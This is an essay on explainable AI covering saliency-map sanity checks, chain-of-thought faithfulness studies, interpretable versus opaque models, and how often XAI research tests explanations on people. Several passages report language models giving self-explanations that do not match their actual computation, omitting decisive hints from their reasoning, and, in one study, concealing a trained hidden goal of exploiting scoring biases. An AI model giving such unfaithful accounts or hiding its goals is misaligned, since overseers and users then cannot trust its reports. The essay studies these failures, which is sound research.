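Image classifiers had already provided an example of explanations that were plausible without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. By the end, nothing a network had learned remained, so a map of what the trained network relied on should have changed completely. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but maps from two refinements, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

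They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For one of them, Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its label.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network, and the results looked much alike. Someone who sees the outline of a bird naturally concludes that the network relied on the bird. With another method, integrated gradients, the bird also stayed visible as the researchers scrambled the network, but people could easily overlook that the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which against it.

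The randomisation test also has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained more than one object but only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for the trained one. So a method that failed in 2018 may still be useful. Passing the test proves even less than failing it, because a method that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

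Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't show that much, because a map can depend on the weights without correctly describing what the network does with them.

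### A model that explains its own arithmetic

Language models can explain themselves in fluent sentences, so their explanations are plausible almost by default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which the explanation was false. Anthropic's researchers had developed a method that identifies features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they influence one another as the model produces its output. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

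When Claude added the two numbers, one path through the network estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together these gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

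This is an excellent explanation by the rules of conversation because it is short, relevant and familiar, and almost anyone who asked would accept it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing sums internally, so its explanations need not match its method.

People may not be much better at this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. People sometimes didn't know that something had influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people report their reasons, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a response. In their best-known case, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest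 to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

Philosophers still dispute what this case shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. But if Nisbett and Wilson were even partly right, developers who copy the way people explain their own choices may also copy a habit of making up reasons. This risk arises when a system has to explain itself. Miller's advice is less exposed to it than it may seem, because much of the research he relies on is about how people explain outside events or other people's behaviour, which involves little introspection.

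### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it, which works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In the usual test, researchers take a multiple-choice question and add a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then answers C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

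Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
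|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the final answers did not mention the hint. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both their reasoning and their final answer 58.8% of the time, but when the hint was improperly obtained information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7% of the time.

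The method is crude because words like "source" and "pattern", which Young also searched for, can appear for other reasons, and some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Still, an explanation that omits a decisive hint fails by Miller's standard as well as Lipton's. If a user asks why the model chose C rather than B, the hint may be the only reason.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into such tests. In their own version, with three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. But they argue that any verbal account of what a network did must leave things out, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots, the answer changed more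 than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning had therefore helped produce those answers. Further analysis suggested that part of the hint's influence had passed through it. For example, a model that reads the professor's opinion may come up with arguments for C and then choose C because of them. Its arguments would accurately describe the last step but omit what prompted them.

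Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question, to see whether a model that omitted the hint once would mention it on another attempt. If n responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With the professor's hint, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside the right option, extra attempts hardly helped.

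Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its responses to every question would also reach 89% in 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. The measure shows that a model can mention the hint, but users normally get only one response, which may leave it out.

David's preferences came from what he had told the assistant, but an assistant might also infer them from his emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on requests that came with clues to the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and notes. Among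 answers that agreed with the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. On all 15 models, this happened less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

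Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers in each condition matched the user's preference. Some of these matches were therefore probably coincidences, in which case there was no influence to disclose in the reasoning. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on an assistant with access to their files, because they are least likely to learn of an influence they didn't mention.

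Models can sometimes identify bad reasoning of their own that they didn't flag at the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its work in a separate session and flagged an illogical step in its answers to all 13 questions where people had confirmed one. It also flagged illogical steps in its answers to 40 other questions, which makes the result less impressive.

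Training can make reasoning more faithful, at least in simple settings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time in training, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Several changes to the training method made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the prompt. One of them also made the model much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

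### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers can also test a model's account of itself by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should do this. The test doesn't require planting hints or asking people whether the explanation sounds right. Scriven had proposed much the same test of a person's understanding.

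They gave a language model a description of a patient, for example, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

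If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. (The full name is "normalised simulatability gain", but this isn't simulatability in Lipton's sense.)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that models' explanations are informative, and it suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

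But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

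Prediction can't expose every false explanation. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to small sums, because that method and the one Claude actually uses both give the right total. The false explanation does no harm to a person deciding whether to rely on Claude's sums, but it could seriously mislead someone looking for a hidden motive, because a model may behave just as its explanation suggests in every case that anyone thinks of trying.

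### Finding the mechanism first

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability prefer to find out what a model does before considering how to explain it to an audience. Their most persuasive evidence comes from changing a model's internals. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they saw features for Texas become active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Lipton had complained that nobody could say whether a picture of a network's workings was right, but this experiment could have shown that the claim about Texas was wrong.

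With their tools, the researchers could sometimes tell real reasoning from invented reasoning. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but they found no evidence that it had run one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that scored it. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but they found features connected with the goal inside the model.

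These results support the view that an explanation must first be true of the model, because tailoring Claude's account of its sum to the listener would not have made it correct. But the results are still far from something David could use. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

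People who find the mechanism still have to decide how to describe it. Anthropic's account of the addition is much like the explanations Miller describes. Its foil is the school method that readers expect. It mentions the two paths that differ from that method and leaves out most of the computation. It also has to stop somewhere, though one could go on to ask how the network stores the rule about last digits or why training produced it.

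The vocabulary is a choice too. IAIFI, an MIT-led research institute for AI and physics, summarises work that describes addition in language models geometrically, with the model representing numbers as spirals in a space with thousands of dimensions and adding by rotating them. The two accounts may describe different models, but both could be true of the same one. Turning a ten-position dial nine steps from 6 gives 5, the same answer as a table of last digits. The choice between them may depend on the audience, since a mathematician might prefer the dial and a schoolteacher the table.

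A poorly chosen label can make an explanation unfaithful even after researchers have found the right mechanism. Anthropic found that Claude replies by default that it lacks information, and that certain features suppress this reply when a question is about someone famous. The researchers call them "known entity" or "known answer" features. But the features can also become active when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes up an answer. Anyone who took "known answer" literally would wrongly conclude that Claude had the answer in those cases.

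People can choose among true descriptions, but that doesn't make every description acceptable. The model doesn't carry the 1 in either the dial or the table, so a description that says it does is false.

### Where truth and persuasion still conflict

The two demands mostly apply at different stages. Someone first has to find out what the model did, and Miller's findings then help decide which parts of it to tell whom. The explanation given to the refused applicant who had changed jobs met both demands. Every number in it came from the scoring software, and the program left out her debts because they didn't answer her question.

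The order isn't strict, because the question affects what researchers look for. In Anthropic's Dallas experiment, researchers needed a foil, the capital of another state, before they could test what the Texas features did.

Lipton's and Miller's positions still conflict when the aim is trust. Miller's passage lets an explainer give more weight to whether people will accept an explanation of the causes than to how likely it is, and dividing the work into stages doesn't change that. Lipton's argument is stronger here, because an explanation that raises trust in a bad model as much as in a good one gives people no reason to trust either. Miller's requirement that explanations be true or likely would rule out the worst cases, but only if the explainer has some evidence about the causes, and Claude apparently had no evidence of how it had added 36 and 59.

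An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out, even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, but doesn't mention her postcode, which counted for more. The lender could say that its explanation was incomplete, not false. But the applicant would expect it to refuse someone from a richer district with the same missed payment, and she might well be wrong. The test that Mayne and colleagues used on language models would detect this problem, and it gives a fairly good idea of when an omission becomes harmful.

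Sometimes there may be no explanation that is both short and true. If a lender's model relied on many inputs that each had a small effect, like the model in Lipton's diabetes example, an explanation citing any two of them would be misleading, however convincing. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that no small set of facts had decided her application, but that would give her nothing to correct or dispute.

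## The reply that opaque models should be replaced or tested

A lender whose model bases each decision on hundreds of inputs could replace it with one that people can read, or leave it unexplained and test whether it treats applicants properly. Cynthia Rudin recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions. The philosophers Maya Krishnan and Alex John London argue for something close to the testing approach.

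### Rudin's case against explaining

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gets the original's prediction wrong for one defendant in ten, and a judge can't tell which ones. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on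 race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. A linear imitation could have attributed patterns to race that came from age and criminal history. She prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

This objection applies to imitations, but not to every explanation. "Changing jobs took eight points off your score" was true of the lender's scoring software, although it left out too much for anyone to rebuild the software from it. Rudin could answer that the lender knew this only because its software added up points, which is the kind of model she recommends.

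### Three rules against 130 factors

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin sets against it a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from court records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
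3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the whole model, and on the Broward County data its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without examining them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

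Anyone can find fault with these rules in a few minutes. They predict no arrest for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, but predict arrest once she turns 21. They predict arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record, but not for a woman of 19 with the same record. A defence lawyer can see this and dispute whether a court should use sex this way. With COMPAS, by contrast, Rudin suspects that many judges don't even know that the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

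Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of 130-item forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if the company published it. The three rules' tie with COMPAS shows that courts may not need to buy a secret formula, but it is little evidence of how the rules would compare with a neural network. For that comparison, Rudin relies on other studies in which simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

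### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes this claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rose, but Rudin points out that the chart wasn't generated from any data. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque credit model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.

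She adds that comparisons on a fixed data set miss part of the benefit of interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results let the team find and correct problems in the data, which helped much more than the choice of algorithm.

Her theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a small distance of the best. When the data leave a lot of uncertainty, many different models will be about equally accurate. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields, not as a proof, and a developer may still struggle to find one. The argument is most promising for predicting outcomes like rearrest, which depend on many things that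 courts don't record.

The simplest models score well below more complex ones on recent benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on many tables and rates them with the Elo system from chess. The best linear entry scored 919 and the best entry overall, a neural network, scored 1,569, so the network would be expected to win about 98% of comparisons between the two. In *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear entry won 29% of its comparisons, against 56% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On a larger leaderboard of 51 data sets, Kumo-Tabular won about 95% of its comparisons.

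These figures count wins, though, and a method can lose nearly every comparison by a tiny margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each input, and sometimes a surface for a pair of inputs, then adds up the results. With one set of inputs, it scored 0.8430 against CatBoost's 0.8439. The study's preset threshold for a meaningful difference was 0.005, and by that standard the readable model was no worse than any of its nine rivals. It also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while one of the pretrained networks took over 19 minutes.

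The size of the gap varies a lot between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets, with scores from 0 to 1. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.04 of the best opaque model on four of them, but fell short by 0.19 on another. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that opaque models were more accurate than readable ones across 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, but only by a limited margin.

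So Rudin is right that the trade-off isn't a law, but a developer can't assume it will be absent. It's also hard to know in advance which readable method to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of them on 216 data sets. Properties of the data gave a good idea of which method would best predict a number, but no useful guidance when the task was to choose between two classes, as in refusing or granting bail.

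Rudin proposed two rules for such cases. The stricter would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The evidence strongly supports the milder rule, because the only way to learn how much less accurate a readable model is in a given use, if at all, is to build both models and compare them.

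### Readable in name

Lipton objected that a model isn't readable just because it is a linear model, rule list or decision tree. Rudin mostly agrees. She says there can't be an all-purpose definition of interpretability, and for tabular data she recommends models with very few parts, since people can hold only about seven things in mind. Her three rules easily pass Lipton's test of simulatability.

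The glass-box models that do well in accuracy comparisons are often hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces explainable boosting machines and similar methods learn for pairs of inputs are so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six data sets, the resulting model was about as accurate as additive models that use no pairs, and nearly as accurate as the more complicated ones. A hospital that reads that a glass-box model matches a neural network should therefore ask whether its doctors could read that particular model. Billa and colleagues sort their 16 methods by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, but they found no consistent way to compare how readable models of different classes are.

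Miller's distinction between finding causes and explaining an event raises a further difficulty. A decision tree contains the causes of all its predictions, but a person or program still has to choose which ones to present. Suppose a 22-year-old defendant with three prior offences asks why Rudin's rules predict his arrest but not that of his 25-year-old friend, who also has three. The rule that applies to him uses his age and his record, but only his age explains the difference. A lawyer can make that selection in her head when there are three rules, but a tree of depth 20 can give 20 true conditions for a single prediction, and the defendant may be no better off than with a list of feature attributions.

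### Testing for the thing one wants

Lipton asked researchers to say what an interpretation is for. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan suggests that researchers who do so may find they don't need one. She argues that people usually want an interpretation as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Treating interpretability as the problem to solve makes it easy to overlook other ways of achieving those ends.

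A lender worried about racial discrimination can compare refusal rates for applicants of different races who have similar incomes and repayment records. It can also score the same applications twice, changing only the postcode. Neither test requires understanding the model, and both could reveal a problem that a list of named weights would hide.

Krishnan also separates the causes of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, gives the example of someone who is asked why she gave an answer and describes how her neurons were firing. Her account might be accurate, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the answer. A complete trace of a neural network could also be accurate without justifying the output. Krishnan thinks her arguments give reason to doubt that the concept of interpretability is coherent and important, but don't make a decisive case for dropping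 it.

London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs were effective. Theories, by contrast, have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London concludes that where people understand the causes poorly, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible account of why something should work.

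He reads the pneumonia case differently from most people who cite it. The prediction about asthmatics was correct for patients under standard practice, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who would be safe without that care. He thinks that the case calls for matching the data to the decision, and that a readable model could even make matters worse by leading doctors to treat its associations as causes.

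London would have regulators approve these systems much as they approve drugs. They would permit each system only for the tasks on which developers had validated it with data from several places. Before doctors adopted it, a trial would compare its effect on patients with that of standard care, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance that patients gain something in return for lost accuracy. Rudin's stricter rule applies only where no accuracy is lost. They disagree mainly about models that look equally or almost equally accurate on past records. Rudin thinks that reading a model will often reveal mistakes that don't show up in the records, while London would rather run a better test.

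### What tests leave out

Someone has to think of a test before running it. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma pattern because it appeared as a rule in one program's output. Rudin gives another case, in which a network that analyzed chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular kind of machine. She thinks a readable model, or even an explanation of the opaque one, would have revealed this.

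The trials London recommends would catch some failures that nobody had foreseen. Accuracy might drop at a hospital with different X-ray machines, for example, which would reveal a problem but not its cause. A trial of the pneumonia model would probably have exposed the asthma problem too, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatics home. Reading the rule exposed the problem without putting those patients at risk.

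Past records also have gaps. A lender, for example, can measure how many of the applicants it approved defaulted, but not how many of those it refused would have repaid. To find that out, it would have to lend to some applicants its model rejects.

The other limit of testing is that it can't tell the person affected whether the decision about her was right. A test might show that a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants and equally accurate for every race, but a woman the lender refused still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. To find out, she needs reasons that she can check. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need to know a decision's rationale to question and challenge it, and that releasing information about the system isn't enough. American law has long recognised something like this for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974,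 companies such as FICO supply a list of reasons, generally no more than four, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*.

Krishnan could reply that the applicant needs a justification rather than a causal history. That seems right, but the justification has to mention the facts the lender acted on. Otherwise the lender could give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its decision, which is the kind of explanation Lipton feared. Statistical tests can show that a policy is good on the whole, but they can't replace an answer to an applicant who thinks the lender got her case wrong.

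### Doctors are part of the system

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) answer that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too. A diagnostic program helps patients only if doctors read its output, believe it and act on it, and patients accept the treatment. A program that is more accurate in the laboratory may do less good in a hospital if doctors ignore it.

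They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. The aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Doctors who use an opaque diagnostic system could easily belong to all three groups.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Let a be the system's accuracy, d the doctors' accuracy on their own, and f the share of cases in which doctors follow the system. If whether they follow it has nothing to do with whether it is right, their combined accuracy is

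f × a + (1 − f) × d

Suppose doctors alone are right 85% of the time. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable system is right 92% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. Doctors would then be right 90% of the time with the opaque system and 91.3% with the readable one. But the opaque system would lead to better results if doctors followed it in more than 63% of cases, which a hospital might achieve by showing them the results of a good trial.

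The formula also leaves out whether doctors follow the system in the right cases, which matters most. A readable model that made them accept more of its errors would have a high f but do harm. Hatherley and colleagues give reasons to expect readable models to help, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

One part of Hatherley and colleagues' argument conflicts with Lipton's warning about institutional prejudice. They say designers may be justified in catering to doctors' preference for interpretable systems even if it is only a prejudice, since patients don't benefit from a system that doctors won't use. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a program this year, but as a general policy it would leave the prejudice in place and reward designers for any explanation that made doctors comfortable, including a false one.

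Their broader point is much more convincing. Doctors and the system treat the patient together, so a measure of performance that ignores the doctors is incomplete. London's proposal handles this better than his slogan suggests, because a trial that counts deaths and recoveries includes the effects of everything doctors do with the system's advice. The objection applies mainly to people who take a high score on held-out data as proof that a system will help. Grote judges the alternatives similarly in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it may stop a model from working in new settings or make doctors and machines worse at deciding together.

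On that view, even rough explanations could be worth having. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation that only approximates an opaque system can still make doctors who use the system more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Rudin's complaint that such explanations are sometimes wrong doesn't refute this, since a doctor may be better off with an imperfect explanation than with none. But it does mean that someone has to measure how often the explanations mislead doctors.

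### What would decide it in a given use

A court could compare a short rule list for bail decisions with the best opaque model on cases from later years in its own district. If the difference fell within a margin that the court had set beforehand, Rudin's position would be very hard to reject, because defendants would gain reasons they could dispute and the court would lose almost no accuracy. The margin should be chosen carefully, because even a small difference can affect many people. In a national screening programme for a million people, half a percentage point of accuracy is 5,000 wrong results. The court should also check that lawyers and judges can spot a bad rule that has been deliberately added, because the readable model loses much of its advantage if they can't.

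London's argument is stronger for photographs of the retina. A single pixel means nothing, so three rules about pixels wouldn't help anyone. Specialists can also check most diagnoses soon afterwards. But Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as the networks they came from, so a hospital should still look for an interpretable alternative. Evidence for the opaque system would be a clear lead in accuracy across different cameras and each group of patients, followed by a trial in which more patients kept their sight.

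If doctors in such a trial often overruled the system when it was right, Hatherley and colleagues would have a case for trying a less accurate system that doctors could understand. The hospital could then randomly assign doctors to either system and compare how their patients did.

Testing a lender's model on thousands of applications is the best way to find out whether it discriminates, and this works equally well on readable and opaque models. But a refused applicant also needs to know why she was refused. If the lender can't accurately extract those reasons from an opaque model, it has grounds to use a simpler one, even if the simpler one makes slightly more mistakes.

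## How often explainable AI research studies people, and why so seldom

Only experiments with people can show whether lawyers notice a bad rule, or whether doctors follow a readable system more willingly than an opaque one. Miller suspected that researchers in explainable AI seldom ran such experiments. In 2017 he checked this against a small sample of papers in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, written with two Melbourne colleagues, the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg.

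Miller and his colleagues took their paper's title from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on letting programmers make the design decisions, because they design for themselves. Miller's group thought AI researchers were doing the same with explanations, since the people who understood a model best were deciding what counted as a good explanation of it. The group expected this to fail in many cases.

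### The 2017 sample

The sample was a reading list of 23 items on the website of a workshop on explainable AI, compiled by the organisers from researchers' suggestions. Miller's group excluded Tania Lombrozo's survey of the psychology research they were recommending, and judged five more items to be off topic, which left 17. They scored each paper on whether it drew on research into how people explain things and whether its explanations had been tested on people.

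Five of the 17 papers cited such research, and only one got the top score for building on it. That score is doubtful, because it was meant for algorithms derived from social science, and the appendix lists the paper as a survey, with no algorithm to test.

More of the papers included tests with people than later accounts suggest. Three of the 17 were surveys or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four (29%) included a study with people, among them Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME. Miller and his colleagues still concluded that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken". *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reported that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing, but the table in the 2017 paper contradicts this.

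Miller's group called their survey "merely illustrative", and 17 papers from one reading list can't establish much about a whole field.

### Larger counts

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those studies used experts in the relevant field, or about 16 papers, 5% of the total. In a third of the papers, the only evidence for the method was a few examples that looked reasonable. Automated tests became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

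Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers (31%) on counterfactual explanations, even though supporters claim that these explanations suit the way people think. Many of the studies only compared counterfactual explanations in general with no explanation. Researchers tested the method they were proposing in just 25 papers, and compared one method with another in seven. Keane and colleagues think Miller's survey may have convinced the field that counterfactual explanations mattered. If so, psychology influenced this research, but researchers then built about 100 methods and mostly didn't check whether people found them useful.

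Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

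The true share is almost certainly higher. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any study described only in the body of a paper. It also required a word like "user" or "human" just before a word from a short list. The list included "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 200 participants".

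The total of 18,254 is also too large, because it includes papers that make no claim about users, such as those in which scientists use explanation methods to look for patterns in their data. Suh and colleagues accept this but think such papers are a small minority. They add that even if the true number of studies were ten times as high, the share would be only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read every paper in their sample, found a share about 31 times the original 0.7%. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.7% is not a reliable estimate of how often researchers test explanations on people.

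Many of the 128 studies were also weak. In 13 of them the authors didn't say how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Participants often just said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had grammatical or logical mistakes. So even a count that misses some user studies can overstate how much good evidence there is.

The newest count is from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model found user studies in 11% of the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. In 2025, the share was 19% at a computer vision conference and 20% at a language processing conference. Nauta and colleagues sampled both of those conferences as well as the three machine-learning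 ones, so the drop from their 22% to 11% isn't good evidence that user studies have become less common.

| Count | Papers covered | Number | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Workshop reading list, 2017 | 14 | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | New methods at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues | Counterfactual explanations, to 2021 | 117 | 31% |
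| Suh and colleagues | Scopus database, past decade | 18,254 | At least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 617 | 11% |

About 19% of the 617 papers were on mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't count user studies separately for these papers. But their share ranged from 8% to 30%, depending on the conference and year, while the share of papers with user studies stayed between 9% and 11%. So the growth of mechanistic interpretability probably doesn't explain why user studies are rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly exempt such research from their criticism if its main goal is to understand networks scientifically. That seems fair, because someone who wants to know how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't have to show that the answer helps customers. A company that sells the same technique to auditors does have to show that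 it helps them.

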